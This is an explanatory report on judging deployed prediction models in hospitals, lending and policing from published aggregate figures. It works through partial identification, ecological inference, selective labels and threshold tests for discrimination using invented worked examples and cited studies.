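# Monitoring a deployed prediction model from aggregate outcomes that its own decisions shape

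## The monitoring problem and the terms it needs

A prediction model estimates how likely an event is in an individual case, such as a patient returning to hospital within thirty days, a borrower defaulting or a defendant missing a court date. Organisations use these estimates to decide whom to treat, lend to or detain. Monitoring a model means checking how well it works once it is in use. Many people with a stake in the answer see only aggregate figures, such as a hospital's yearly deaths or a bank's default rate, and decisions based on the model have helped to produce those figures. If a hospital's model identifies the patients most likely to die, and doctors then save some of them, the hospital records fewer of the deaths that the model predicted.

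The provider is the organisation that runs the model and acts on its predictions. The overseer is anyone who judges the model from outside without running it, such as a regulator, an auditor, or a member of the public who reads an annual report.

### From prediction to published figure

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) traces most of the path from the model to the overseer. The provider knows some facts X about a case, and the model uses them to estimate a risk R(X). A decision rule turns this estimate into an action, usually by acting if R(X) is above a threshold t. An outcome Y follows. For example, the British QRISK score estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Under the national guidelines described in *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*, doctors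 should consider statins for anyone who scores above 10%. At the end of the path, someone adds up the outcomes over all cases and publishes the aggregate outcome, which is a total or a rate.

Factors unrelated to the quality of the predictions can also affect outcomes. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot study that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool for recommending employment programmes to jobseekers. The caseworkers largely ignored it. An overseer who looked only at employment totals would have learned almost nothing about how good the recommendations were.

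Overseers would prefer to see the whole path, record by record. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) explains why they seldom do. Organisations keep their systems secret, and privacy concerns weigh against handing over individual records. Auditors have few legal precedents or standards to appeal to, so they get data mostly on the audited organisation's terms. The European Union has begun to require audits, but mainly of online platforms and less of the models that public services use. Data protection authorities may have the legal power to investigate further but lack the resources. Liu and colleagues note that outside vendors also rarely disclose their inputs or methods, citing trade secrecy.

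Sometimes the provider has little to disclose. According to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, 70.7% of hospitals using machine learning in 2024 reported checking the accuracy of all or most of their models, and 58.1% evaluated and monitored them after putting them into use. On those figures, about four in ten of these hospitals had no record of how their models performed in use to give an overseer, even if they were willing to share one.

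### A worked example

The rest of this report uses one invented example. A hospital system has 100,000 patients, of whom 10,000 would have an adverse event without treatment. The model flags 20,000 patients for a preventive treatment, including 6,000 of those 10,000. Every flagged patient receives the treatment and no one else does. It prevents half of the 6,000 events and causes none. That leaves 3,000 events among flagged patients and 4,000 among the rest, so the hospital system publishes a count of 7,000.

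| | Event if untreated | No event if untreated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6,000 | 14,000 | 20,000 |
| Not flagged | 4,000 | 76,000 | 80,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |

Nobody can observe this table. A patient's untreated outcome, written Y(0), is what happens if the model's decision leads to no action, and the treated outcome, Y(1), is what happens if it does lead to action. Only one of the two can be observed for each patient. Of the flagged patients, 17,000 have no event. Treatment prevented an event in 3,000 of them, and the other 14,000 would not have had one even without treatment, but the event count does not distinguish between these groups.

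A model may have to be judged against outcomes that no one can see, because a doctor deciding whether to start a treatment needs to know the patient's risk without it. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021) observe in *Invited Commentary* that using a risk score to start treatment assumes that the score gives this untreated risk. Often it does not. The developers of QRISK3, a version of the score above, started with people who were not on statins but ignored any statins those people took up later. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) explain in *Prediction meets causal inference* that the resulting figures describe a population in which some people are under treatment. If the statins work, the figures underestimate untreated risk, and a doctor who takes them for untreated risk will treat too few people.

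The standard measures of performance come from the table. The base rate is the share of all cases whose untreated outcome is the event, here 10%. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the event that the model flags, here 6,000 of 10,000, or 60%. Precision, which medical authors call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that have the event, here 6,000 of 20,000, or 30%. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model classifies correctly. These are the 6,000 it correctly flagged and the 76,000 it correctly did not flag, or 82% of the total.

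A model that flagged nobody would have an accuracy of 90%, because it would be right about 90,000 patients, but it would prevent nothing. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, class accuracy among the measures on which a wrong model can score better than the correct one at most of the thresholds that matter in medicine.

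Two further measures, calibration and discrimination, apply to the predicted probabilities before any threshold is set. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 30% of the patients to whom the model gives a 30% risk should have the event. Discrimination is how well the model ranks cases with the event above cases without it. It is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the event has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUC of 0.5 means no ability to rank, and 1 means perfect ranking. The model in the example has an AUC of 0.72 when cases are ranked only by whether it flags them and ties count as half.

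A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. Van Calster and colleagues imagine dividing all of a cancer model's probabilities by 100. The ranking, and so the AUC, would stay the same, but no patient would reach the threshold for surgery.

The last term is identification, which concerns what data can establish. A quantity is identified when only one value of it is consistent with the observable data and the stated assumptions. *Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023) formally requires that no two values of the unknown produce the same distribution of data. A quantity is partially identified when the data and assumptions confine it to a range, and *Unifying Statistical and Mathematical Modeling Through a Causal Inference Lens* (2025) adds that this range must be narrower than the one originally possible. Such a range can still be useful, which is the theme of Molinari's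 *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020).

Suppose a second hospital system also has 100,000 patients and 20,000 flags, and 8,000 of its patients would have the event if untreated. Its model flags only 2,000 of those 8,000, and treatment again prevents half of the events among the flagged, so this system also publishes a count of 7,000. Its model has a sensitivity of 25%, compared with 60% for the first model and 20% for flagging at random. The published count alone therefore does not identify sensitivity, however large the sample, though it may set bounds on it.

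### Four meanings of "working"

The question "how well is it working?" can mean whether the model predicts untreated outcomes, whether it predicts the outcomes that occur, whether its decisions are good, or whether deploying it improved outcomes. Even an excellent model under an excellent policy need not do well on all four. People easily confuse these questions, partly because they might expect such a model to do well on all of them.

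Start with prediction. Scoring the example's model against the outcomes that occur, instead of the untreated ones, gives a visibly worse model:

| Measure | On untreated outcomes | On outcomes that occur |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 43% |
| Precision | 30% | 15% |
| Accuracy | 82% | 79% |
| AUC of the flag | 0.72 | 0.62 |

The predictions are identical in both columns, and the outcomes differ only because the treatment worked. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, describe the same effect in hospital readmissions. If clinicians arrange early follow-up for the patients at highest predicted risk, and the follow-up works, precision computed from the recorded outcomes is too low. The error can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Fybish and Susnjak (2025),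 in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast readmission models with models that predict death, where a high predicted risk may lead a clinical team to withdraw life-saving treatment. The patient then dies, and the prediction counts as correct.

Whether the decisions are good depends on how much harm a needless treatment does compared with the good a needed one does, which the table does not show. Van Calster and colleagues work through this trade-off for a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Performing extensive surgery on everyone above a 10% risk amounts to accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. The clinicians consulted about the model put the sensible threshold anywhere from 5% to 40%, and at 40% the limit is three unnecessary operations for every two necessary ones. The running example has 14,000 needless treatments and 6,000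 needed ones, or about 2.3 to 1. That ratio is well within the limit at a 10% threshold, but it exceeds the limit at 40%, where treating nobody would be better.

Good decisions also depend on who responds to treatment, and a model that predicts risk well may not identify those people. Liu and colleagues distinguish targeting by baseline risk from targeting by the effect of the intervention. Suppose another rule also flags 20,000 patients but catches only 4,500 of the 10,000 future events, so its sensitivity is 45%, compared with 60% for the original rule. If those patients respond better, so that treatment prevents 80% of their events, the new rule averts 3,600 events instead of 3,000, and the published count falls to 6,400. A provider might still prefer to treat the patients at highest risk. Liu and colleagues accept that this can be a defensible aim, but they want it stated openly.

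Whether deployment improved outcomes depends on what would have happened without the model. If the hospital previously treated no one, deploying the model reduced the count from 10,000 events to 7,000. But suppose doctors had already been giving the same treatment to 30,000 patients on their own judgement, including 7,000 who would otherwise have had an event. They were preventing 3,500 events, so the count before deployment was 6,500. In that case the same model, making the same predictions, increased the count by 500, while sparing 10,000 people treatment.

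In real deployments, other things change at the same time. New Jersey replaced much of its judges' discretion over pretrial detention with an algorithmic risk assessment in 2017, and Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention has fallen by 67% since. They caution that the effect of such tools is hard to separate from the effect of the wider reforms that tend to accompany them. Randomised trials give firmer evidence. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advising based on student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. The evidence they cite on Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System comes from an observational study, which suggested weak or no effects on students' success.

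The answers can even conflict. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy and reserves it for the patients with the longest predicted survival. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre now withholds treatment from the people it would have helped. They die sooner, and the survival gap between the two groups widens. The model's discrimination remains good, so an overseer monitoring the AUC would not detect the harm.

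A model's performance can also fall after deployment because the model is helping, since the patients it helps no longer have the event. Van Amsterdam and colleagues make this point with reference to an outside evaluation of the widely used Epic Sepsis Model. As Liu and colleagues relate, that evaluation found that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital patients. The model may well be as poor as these figures suggest, but telling whether it is poor or helping requires knowing what clinicians did with the alerts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model was well calibrated on historical data and stays so after it starts to guide treatment, then either it changed no treatments or it changed them only where treatment makes no difference. In the running example, if a model correctly gave its flagged patients an average risk of 30%,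 only 15% of them would have the event once it guided treatment.

Three problems make it hard to get any of these answers from an aggregate outcome. First, the aggregate combines flagged and unflagged cases, so very different models can produce the same total. Second, some outcomes are missing because the decision prevents anyone from observing them. For example, a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Researchers call this problem selective labels. Third, acting on the prediction changes other outcomes. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys the field that studies this effect.

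Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) explain in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* that evaluating a model on every case includes outcomes that the intervention has altered, while keeping only the cases without the intervention may leave an unrepresentative group. In the running example, that group is the 80,000 unflagged patients. The model flagged none of the 4,000 events among them, so its sensitivity in this group is zero by construction.

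## What published totals and rates say about a decision rule

Adding up cases hides information even when the model's decisions don't affect any outcomes. Suppose that the treatment in the running example does not work and that the hospital system records every outcome. All 10,000 events then occur, and the annual report gives totals of 100,000 patients, 20,000 flagged patients and 10,000 events.

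To calculate the model's sensitivity, an overseer needs to know how many flagged patients had the event. That number could be as high as 10,000, the total number of events, or as low as zero, because all the events could have occurred among the 80,000 unflagged patients. Sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and precision from 0 to 50%.

Accuracy has a narrower range, from 70% to 90%. If the overlap is a, the model was right about those a patients and about the 70,000 + a patients who had neither a flag nor an event, for a total of 70,000 + 2a correct classifications. A provider with these totals could truthfully claim an accuracy of at least 70%, even if its model had missed every event.

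The same reasoning applies to any totals of N people, F flags and E events. The number of flagged people who had the event is at least F + E − N (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of F and E. These limits are informative when a rule flags nearly everyone or hardly anyone. If the model had flagged 95,000 patients, it would have caught at least 5,000 of the events, and if it had flagged 1,000, it would have caught at most 1,000. Most decision rules flag a minority of people for an uncommon event, so the lower limit is zero.

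### Comparing districts

Overseers often have separate figures for each district or hospital, but a pattern among districts need not hold among the people who live in them. Statisticians call the assumption that it does the ecological fallacy. For example, the districts with the most flags could also have the most events even if the model flags the wrong people within each district.

Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) compares correlations across groups with correlations among individuals, using the 1930 United States census. The correlation between the percentage of residents who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate was 0.946 across the country's nine census divisions and 0.773 across the 48 states. Among individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was only 0.203. For foreign birth and illiteracy, the correlation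 was positive among individuals (0.118) but negative across the divisions (−0.619). About 10% of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with 3% of people born in the country. The reversal can happen if immigrants settle mainly in places where few native-born people are illiterate.

Robinson attributed the gap to a problem that also affects the hospital totals. A district's percentages come from the row and column totals of its table, and many different tables have the same row and column totals.

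Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, illustrate the ecological fallacy with the 1968 presidential election. In North Carolina, the segregationist candidate George Wallace did best in counties with larger Black populations. Yet in a survey covering the former Confederate states, only 0.3% of Black voters reported voting for him. His support came from white voters, who were more likely to vote for him where they had more Black neighbours. Similarly, hospitals with sicker patients might have more flags and more events even if a prediction model flagged the wrong patients within each hospital.

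District figures are still useful, because they can narrow the range. The technique dates from a 1953 paper by Duncan and Davis, and Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone Ecological Inference*, describe it under its usual name, the method of bounds. The overseer works out the lowest and highest possible overlap in each district and then adds them up. Suppose the hospital system has two districts:

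| | Patients | Flagged | Events | Lowest overlap | Highest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20,000 | 18,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| South | 80,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Both | 100,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |

Only 2,000 patients in North have no flag, so at least 4,000 of the 6,000 events there happened to flagged patients. South has only 2,000 flagged patients, so at most 2,000 of its events happened to flagged patients. Sensitivity must now lie between 40% and 80%, precision between 20% and 40%, and accuracy between 78% and 86%. These bounds are sharp, so tightening them would require further data or assumptions.

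The improvement depends on the districts being very different. If the provider had flagged 20% of patients in both districts, and 10% of patients in both had the event, sensitivity could still be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

Even a guaranteed sensitivity of 40% does not show that the model can distinguish between patients in the same district. A provider that knew only that North has sicker patients than South could flag 90% of North and 2.5% of South by lottery. It would expect to catch 5,400 events in North and 100 in South, for a sensitivity of 55%.

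### Assumptions that give a single answer

Researchers have long wanted a single estimate instead of a range, and the attempt to get one from aggregate data is called ecological inference. The methods start from what Kuriwaki and McCartan call the accounting identity. A district's event rate is the average of the rate among its flagged patients and the rate among its unflagged patients, weighted by the size of each group. If f is the event rate among flagged patients and u the rate among unflagged ones, the two districts give

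North: 0.90 f + 0.10 u = 0.30

South: 0.025 f + 0.975 u = 0.05

Each district has its own event rates, f for flagged patients and u for unflagged ones, so two districts give four unknowns but only two equations. The oldest method, Goodman's regression, assumes that f and u are on average the same in every district. This leaves two unknowns, and solving for them gives f = 32.9% and u = 4.3%. The overlap between flags and events would then be about 6,570, and sensitivity would be 66%. The neighbourhood model instead assumes that flagged and unflagged patients in the same district have the same event rate, as they would if a lottery chose whom to flag. Sensitivity is then 55%.

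Neither assumption suits a prediction model. The neighbourhood model assumes that the flags are useless within a district. Goodman's regression assumes that flagged patients have the same event rate in every district, but their rate will usually be higher in districts with sicker patients. If the rule flags everyone whose risk is above 20%, for example, more of the flagged patients in those districts are likely to be far above 20%.

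Gary King's *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (1997) combines regression with the method of bounds. King treats each district's f and u as a random draw from one bell-shaped distribution, cut off so that both rates stay between 0 and 100%. The accounting identity restricts each district to the pairs that fit its own totals. In North, for example, f must be between 22% and 33%. King's estimates therefore cannot contradict the published figures, while estimates from Goodman's regression sometimes do. But as Elzayn and colleagues point out, King's method needs much the same assumption as Goodman's, that the rates within each group are unrelated to the group's share of the district.

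Kuriwaki and McCartan show that single estimates in general depend on a condition of this kind. The condition can be weaker if the researcher adjusts for other facts about each district. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) develops an estimator that makes this adjustment without assuming a particular formula. For a hospital system, the overseer might adjust for the average age of each district's patients. Flagged patients in one district would then need to resemble only flagged patients in other districts with a similar average age.

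The people who need these methods lack the individual records, so it is hard for them to check whether such adjustments are enough. Kuriwaki and McCartan tested several methods on election data for which the true values were available. All of the methods overstated how differently racial groups vote and understated how many voters split their ticket between parties. The first error arises partly because Black voters in heavily Black neighbourhoods disproportionately influence the estimate for all Black voters. An overseer of a prediction model faces a similar risk, because the few districts with very high flag rates would dominate the estimate.

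As a compromise, Elzayn and colleagues assume only the direction of a difference. Suppose the overseer believes that flagged patients have more events than unflagged patients in the same district, and that patients with the same flag status have more events in the more heavily flagged district. The first belief implies that sensitivity is above the lottery figure of 55%, and the second that it is below the regression figure of 66%. If the true overlap is 6,000, as in the original table, with 5,500 in North and 500 in South, both beliefs are correct and the true sensitivity of 60% lies between the two figures.

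The range is much narrower than 40% to 80%, but it depends on assuming that flagged patients have more events than their unflagged neighbours. This amounts to assuming that the model predicts better than chance, which is part of what the overseer wants to find out. A small sample of individual records could support the assumption. Elzayn and colleagues took this approach in a study of Covid-19 vaccination by political party. They checked the two directions in about a million linked health and voter records, then applied them to county totals for the whole country. Their range for the gap between Democrats and Republicans was about 67% narrower than the range from the method of bounds, and it excluded zero.

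*Ecological Regression With Partial Identification* also gives bounds rather than a single estimate. It allows the rates within each group to vary with the district's make-up, but only linearly. It tests the method on 8,430 datasets for which the true answer is available, far more than earlier tests used.

### Learning from label proportions

Machine-learning researchers study a related problem called learning from label proportions. They have the characteristics of each case, but they know the outcomes only as proportions within groups, which they call bags. From these data they try to train a model that predicts individual outcomes.

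In *On Learning from Label Proportions*, Yu, Choromanski and colleagues (2014) show that a model that predicts proportions well must also be right about most individuals when outcomes within each bag (group) are nearly uniform. If at least a share 1 − η of a bag has the same outcome, and the model's predicted proportion is off by at most ε, the model is right about at least 1 − 2η − ε of the bag. But if every bag is half events and half non-events, a model can predict every proportion perfectly and still be wrong about every individual.

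This guarantee gives the overseer no new information when the whole hospital system is one bag. Ninety per cent of patients have no event, so η is 0.1. The model flags 20% of patients and 10% have the event, so ε is also 0.1. The formula then gives a minimum accuracy of 70%, the same as the three totals gave at the start.

A different way of grouping patients would give much more. Busa-Fekete, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Easy Learning from Label Proportions*, prove that if the bags are random samples from one population, their totals are enough to estimate the average individual-level error of any model without bias. Their formula works for any score g(x, y) that depends on a case's characteristics x and its outcome y, which is 1 for an event and 0 otherwise. With bags of size k, an event rate of α in the bag and p in the population, the estimate for each case is

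[k(α − p) + p] × g(x, 1) + [k(p − α) + 1 − p] × g(x, 0).

To estimate the overlap between flags and events, let g be 1 for a flagged patient with the event and 0 for everyone else. Averaged over a batch of patients, the formula then needs only the batch's flag and event counts. Suppose the hospital system sorted its patients at random into 1,000 batches of 100 and published both counts for each batch. Batches with more flags would tend to have more events if the model works, but not if it flags patients at random. The overlap could be estimated from the strength of this relationship.

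Larger batches make the estimates noisier. The standard error for sensitivity would be about 4 percentage points with 1,000 batches of 100, but about 40 points with ten batches of 10,000, which would make the estimate almost useless.

Nobody assigns patients to districts or hospitals at random, so these groups do not meet the condition. *Learning from Aggregate Observations* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) also assumes that outcomes within a group are independent given each case's characteristics, and warns that this assumption may fail for data collected group by group. The paper shows that group averages can be enough to recover a model that predicts a quantity, but that comparisons of which of two cases is higher leave the model's overall level unknown. An overseer who learned only that one patient's risk was higher than another's could not tell whether either risk was 5% or 50%.

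### Success rates among the selected

Publishing the precision would answer the original question. If the hospital system reported that 30% of its 20,000 flagged patients had the event, that would be 6,000 patients, and sensitivity would be 60%. Police forces and lenders often have a similar figure, such as the share of searches that find contraband or the share of loans that borrowers repay, which researchers call the hit rate.

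The economist Gary Becker proposed judging decision makers by the success rates of their decisions. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) explain the reasoning in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*. Comparing how often a bank lends to two groups, known as a benchmark test, may mislead if the groups differ in creditworthiness. Becker's outcome test instead compares repayment among those who received loans. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the bank seems to have held them to a higher standard. In police searches, a lower success rate is the possible sign of discrimination. If searches of one group find contraband less often, this suggests that officers search its members on weaker evidence.

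The outcome test infers the decision-maker's standard from the average result, which can mislead because the standard is the lowest risk at which officers search someone, while the hit rate averages over everyone above that level. In an example from Simoiu and colleagues, white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers can tell these types apart and search anyone with a chance of at least 10%, so they find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of Black drivers. The outcome test would indicate bias against Black drivers, although the officers applied the same threshold to everyone. Researchers call this the problem of infra-marginality, because most searches involve drivers whose risk is well above the margin at which officers decide to search.

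*Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) defines the search rate and hit rate in terms of the distribution of risk. If P is the risk of a randomly chosen person in a group and t is the threshold, the search rate is the probability that P is above t, and the hit rate is the average of P among those above t. Both rates depend on the shape of the distribution as well as the threshold, as do the number of flags and their precision in a hospital. If the model's risks are accurate, a precision of 30% shows that the threshold is no higher than 30%, but it could be 10% or 25%.

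Search rates and hit rates together do not show which group faces the lower search threshold, unless we assume something about how risk varies within each group. Simoiu and colleagues construct two situations with the same published figures. In both, officers search 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" drivers, with hit rates of 39% and 44%. In the first, the thresholds are 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue, so officers are harder on red drivers, as their higher search rate and lower hit rate suggest. In the second, the thresholds are 30% for red and 25% for blue, so officers are harder on blue drivers. The figures can still match because risk varies more among blue drivers in the second situation, which makes it easier for officers to tell who is carrying contraband.

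### The threshold test

Simoiu and colleagues respond with a threshold test, which estimates the thresholds and the distributions of risk together. They apply it to North Carolina traffic stops from 2009 to 2014, keeping the 100 largest local departments and leaving out the state patrol, which searches far less often than local police. The remaining data cover 4.5 million stops, with searches in 4.1% of them.

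The model describes each stop in three steps. First, the officer sees the driver's probability of carrying contraband, which is drawn from a distribution specific to the driver's race and the department. The officer then searches the driver if that probability is at or above a threshold, which is also specific to race and department. Finally, the search finds contraband with that same probability. The researchers assume that each distribution of risk is a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 that can take many shapes and is determined by two numbers, one for the average risk and one for how much risk varies.

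Each combination of race and department therefore has three unknowns, the threshold and the two numbers that describe the curve, but only two observations, the search rate and the hit rate. With four racial groups and 100 departments, there would be 1,200 unknowns and 800 observations. The researchers reduce the unknowns to 606 by building each curve from one part that depends only on race and another that depends only on the department. They also assume that thresholds and departments vary around common averages, so data from large departments help with the estimates for small ones.

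Given the number of stops, the model uses only the numbers of searches and successful searches for each group and department, so an outside overseer needs little data to apply it.

Across the 100 departments, the results were:

| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% | 14–16% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% | 3–10% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% | 5–8% |
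| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% | 11–16% |

The hit rates for white and Black drivers differ by only three percentage points, but the estimated threshold for white drivers is about twice that for Black drivers. The threshold test also gives more consistent results than the simpler benchmark and outcome tests, which gave opposite results for Black drivers in 42 of the 100 departments. The threshold test found lower thresholds for Black and Hispanic drivers than for white drivers in nearly every department.

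In Raleigh, the outcome test and the threshold test give opposite results. Officers there searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of those searches, respectively. The outcome test therefore suggests bias against white drivers. The threshold test estimates a lower search threshold for Black drivers (6%) than for white drivers (9%), which suggests bias against Black drivers. In the fitted model, more Black drivers have a high risk of carrying contraband, which raises the average success rate of searches of Black drivers despite the lower threshold. Simoiu and colleagues find some support for this in the records, since stops of Black drivers were three times as likely as stops of white drivers to lead to a search because the officer saw suspected contraband. They acknowledge that it is hard to be sure which test is right.

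The fitted model reproduced the search rates with a typical error of 0.1 percentage points and the hit rates with a typical error of 2.9 points. The near-perfect match on search rates is weak evidence for the model, because each combination of race and department has its own threshold, which can be adjusted during fitting until the search rate matches. The hit rates are a better test because the model has less freedom to match them.

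In another check, the researchers simulated officers who vary their threshold from stop to stop, and the gap between the groups persisted. It also persisted when they analysed the stops separately by year, time of day, age and gender. When they counted only searches based on probable cause and left out those that a driver's probation status might explain, all the thresholds rose, to 40% for white drivers, 38% for Asian drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for Black drivers. When they replaced race with the day of the week and then with the season, they found only small differences, as expected if officers apply much the same standard all year.

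Innocent explanations remain possible. The records do not show which offence the officer suspected, and officers might reasonably accept a lower chance of success when they suspect a more serious one. Officers in heavily policed neighbourhoods might also have a lower threshold for everyone they stop. If more of the drivers there are Black, the department as a whole would seem to treat the groups differently.

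### How much the assumed distributions contribute

Sharad Goel, one of the threshold test's inventors, has since criticised it. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, describe the approach as "sensitive to the exact model form" and say that the data alone do not identify its estimates. The two situations with red and blue drivers show why. The data cannot distinguish them, so the choice between them depends on the model's assumptions. In the North Carolina study, it depends in large part on the assumption that race and department have separate effects on the distribution of risk. This makes the difference in average risk between Black and white drivers the same in every department, on the scale the model uses. Simoiu and colleagues say that without this restriction, their prior assumptions, rather than the data, would identify the model.

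The checks do not remove this dependence. Replacing race with the day of the week shows that the test does not find false differences between groups that are probably alike, but it doesn't show how the test performs when two groups' distributions differ in ways the model assumes they cannot.

Pierson and colleagues later cut the test's running time from hours to minutes by replacing the beta distribution with another family of distributions. They applied the faster test to 2.7 million police stops of pedestrians in New York. Researchers can now try more variations of the model, but they cannot learn from those variations which distribution is true. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2017) covered more than 60 million stops by state patrols and also found a lower threshold for searching Black and Hispanic drivers. Two of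 the 20 states in that analysis supplied only summary figures.

Gaebler and Goel propose a simpler test that does not assume a particular curve. It finds discrimination only when the benchmark test and the outcome test agree. In lending, one group must receive loans less often and also repay them more often. They prove that when both conditions hold, that group faces a higher threshold, provided that the distributions of risk satisfy the monotone likelihood ratio property. This property means that as risk rises, the proportion of people at that risk who belong to a given group either always rises or always falls.

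The proof works because one of the two tests is always right under this condition. If the group has the higher underlying repayment rate, equal thresholds would give it at least as many loans as the other group, so fewer loans are a sign of a higher threshold. If it has the lower underlying rate, its borrowers would repay at a rate no higher than the other group's under equal thresholds, so a higher rate among its borrowers is a sign of a higher threshold. When both signs are present, the overseer does not need to know which case applies.

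The condition can fail when risk is much easier to judge in one group than in the other. Gaebler and Goel construct an example in which a bank lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It lends to 50% of the first group, of whom 62% repay, and to 38% of the second, of whom 67% repay. The combined test wrongly indicates a higher threshold for the second group. They also estimated distributions of risk for lending, law school admissions, bail decisions and police searches, and found that the condition held approximately in all four. The lending estimate relied on repayment data from people who had received loans, because nobody can observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

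Applied to 2.8 million police stops in California, the combined test found widespread discrimination against Black and Hispanic people in search decisions. But the test only ranks the thresholds and doesn't estimate their size, and it is inconclusive when its two parts disagree. It would be inconclusive in Raleigh, where officers searched Black drivers more often and also found contraband on them more often.

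## Outcomes that are seen only for some cases

Selective labels arise when the decision about a case also determines whether anyone sees its outcome. A bank that refuses a loan, for example, doesn't see whether the applicant would have repaid it. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem in machine learning, using bail as an example. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them. Medical researchers had long studied a similar problem, which they call verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be wrong if doctors establish the true diagnosis only for patients they selected for a definitive test.

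Missing outcomes do much less damage when they are missing at random. If a fire destroyed a random 40% of a bank's loan files, the default rate in the remaining files would still be a good estimate of the rate in all of them. But banks lend to people they expect to repay, so their borrowers are usually safer than their applicants as a whole. Liu and colleagues cite research in which evaluating credit models only on approved applicants misrepresented the models' accuracy and fairness across all applicants. According to *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), retraining only on approved applicants can also produce a model arbitrarily far from the one the bank would settle on if it saw every outcome.

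A missing outcome may exist but be unobserved, such as whether an untested patient has an infection. It may also be hypothetical, such as whether a declined applicant would have defaulted on a loan. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) allows for both kinds.

In lending, the bank refuses loans to applicants with a high predicted risk, so the flagged cases are the declined applicants. Their untreated outcome is what would have happened if the bank had lent to them. The bank never observes this outcome, so it cannot measure precision, the share of declined applicants who would have defaulted. In medical testing, sensitivity is often the unknown measure instead. If a hospital tested only its 20,000 flagged patients for an infection and found it in 6,000, precision would be 30%, but sensitivity could be anything from 7%, if all 80,000 untested patients had the infection, to 100%,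 if none did.

### A lending example

Suppose 100,000 people apply to a bank for loans. The bank's model puts every applicant in the correct risk band but cannot distinguish between applicants in the same band. The bank approves everyone in the safest band and a random half of the middle band.

| Band | Default risk | Applicants | Defaults if all approved | Approved | Defaults among approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
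| Safest | 2% | 40,000 | 800 | 40,000 | 800 |
| Middle | 8% | 40,000 | 3,200 | 20,000 | 1,600 |
| Riskiest | 30% | 20,000 | 6,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10% | 100,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 | 2,400 |

The bank publishes a default rate of 4%, because 2,400 of the 60,000 applicants it approved defaulted. If it had also approved the other 40,000, anywhere from none to all of them might have defaulted, for a total of 2,400 to 42,400 defaults. The default rate among all 100,000 applicants is therefore between 2.4% and 42.4%, and its true value is 10%.

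The economist Charles Manski developed worst-case bounds of this kind around 1990. They require only the numbers of applications, approvals and defaults, so an outside overseer can often calculate them. If the bank approves a share a of applicants, and a share p of those default, the default rate among all applicants is between ap and ap + 1 − a. The width of this range is 1 − a, the share of applicants that the bank declines, so a larger sample does not narrow it.

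The range for accuracy is just as wide. The model was right about the 57,600 borrowers who repaid and about any declined applicants who would have defaulted. There could be from none to 40,000 of these applicants, so accuracy is between 57.6% and 97.6%. In fact 7,600 of them would have defaulted, which makes the true accuracy 65.2%. If the bank counted only its borrowers, it would report an accuracy of 96%.

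A second bank has the same mix of applicants but a noisier model. It approves 30,000 people, 25,000 from the safest band and 5,000 from the middle band. Of these, 500 from the safest band and 400 from the middle band default, so the second bank publishes a default rate of 3%, which looks better than the first bank's 4%. But its model is worse at ranking applicants, because it turned down 15,000 people from the safest band while accepting 5,000 who were four times as likely to default. If the first bank had made only 30,000 loans, it could have chosen them all from the safest band and had a default rate of 2%.

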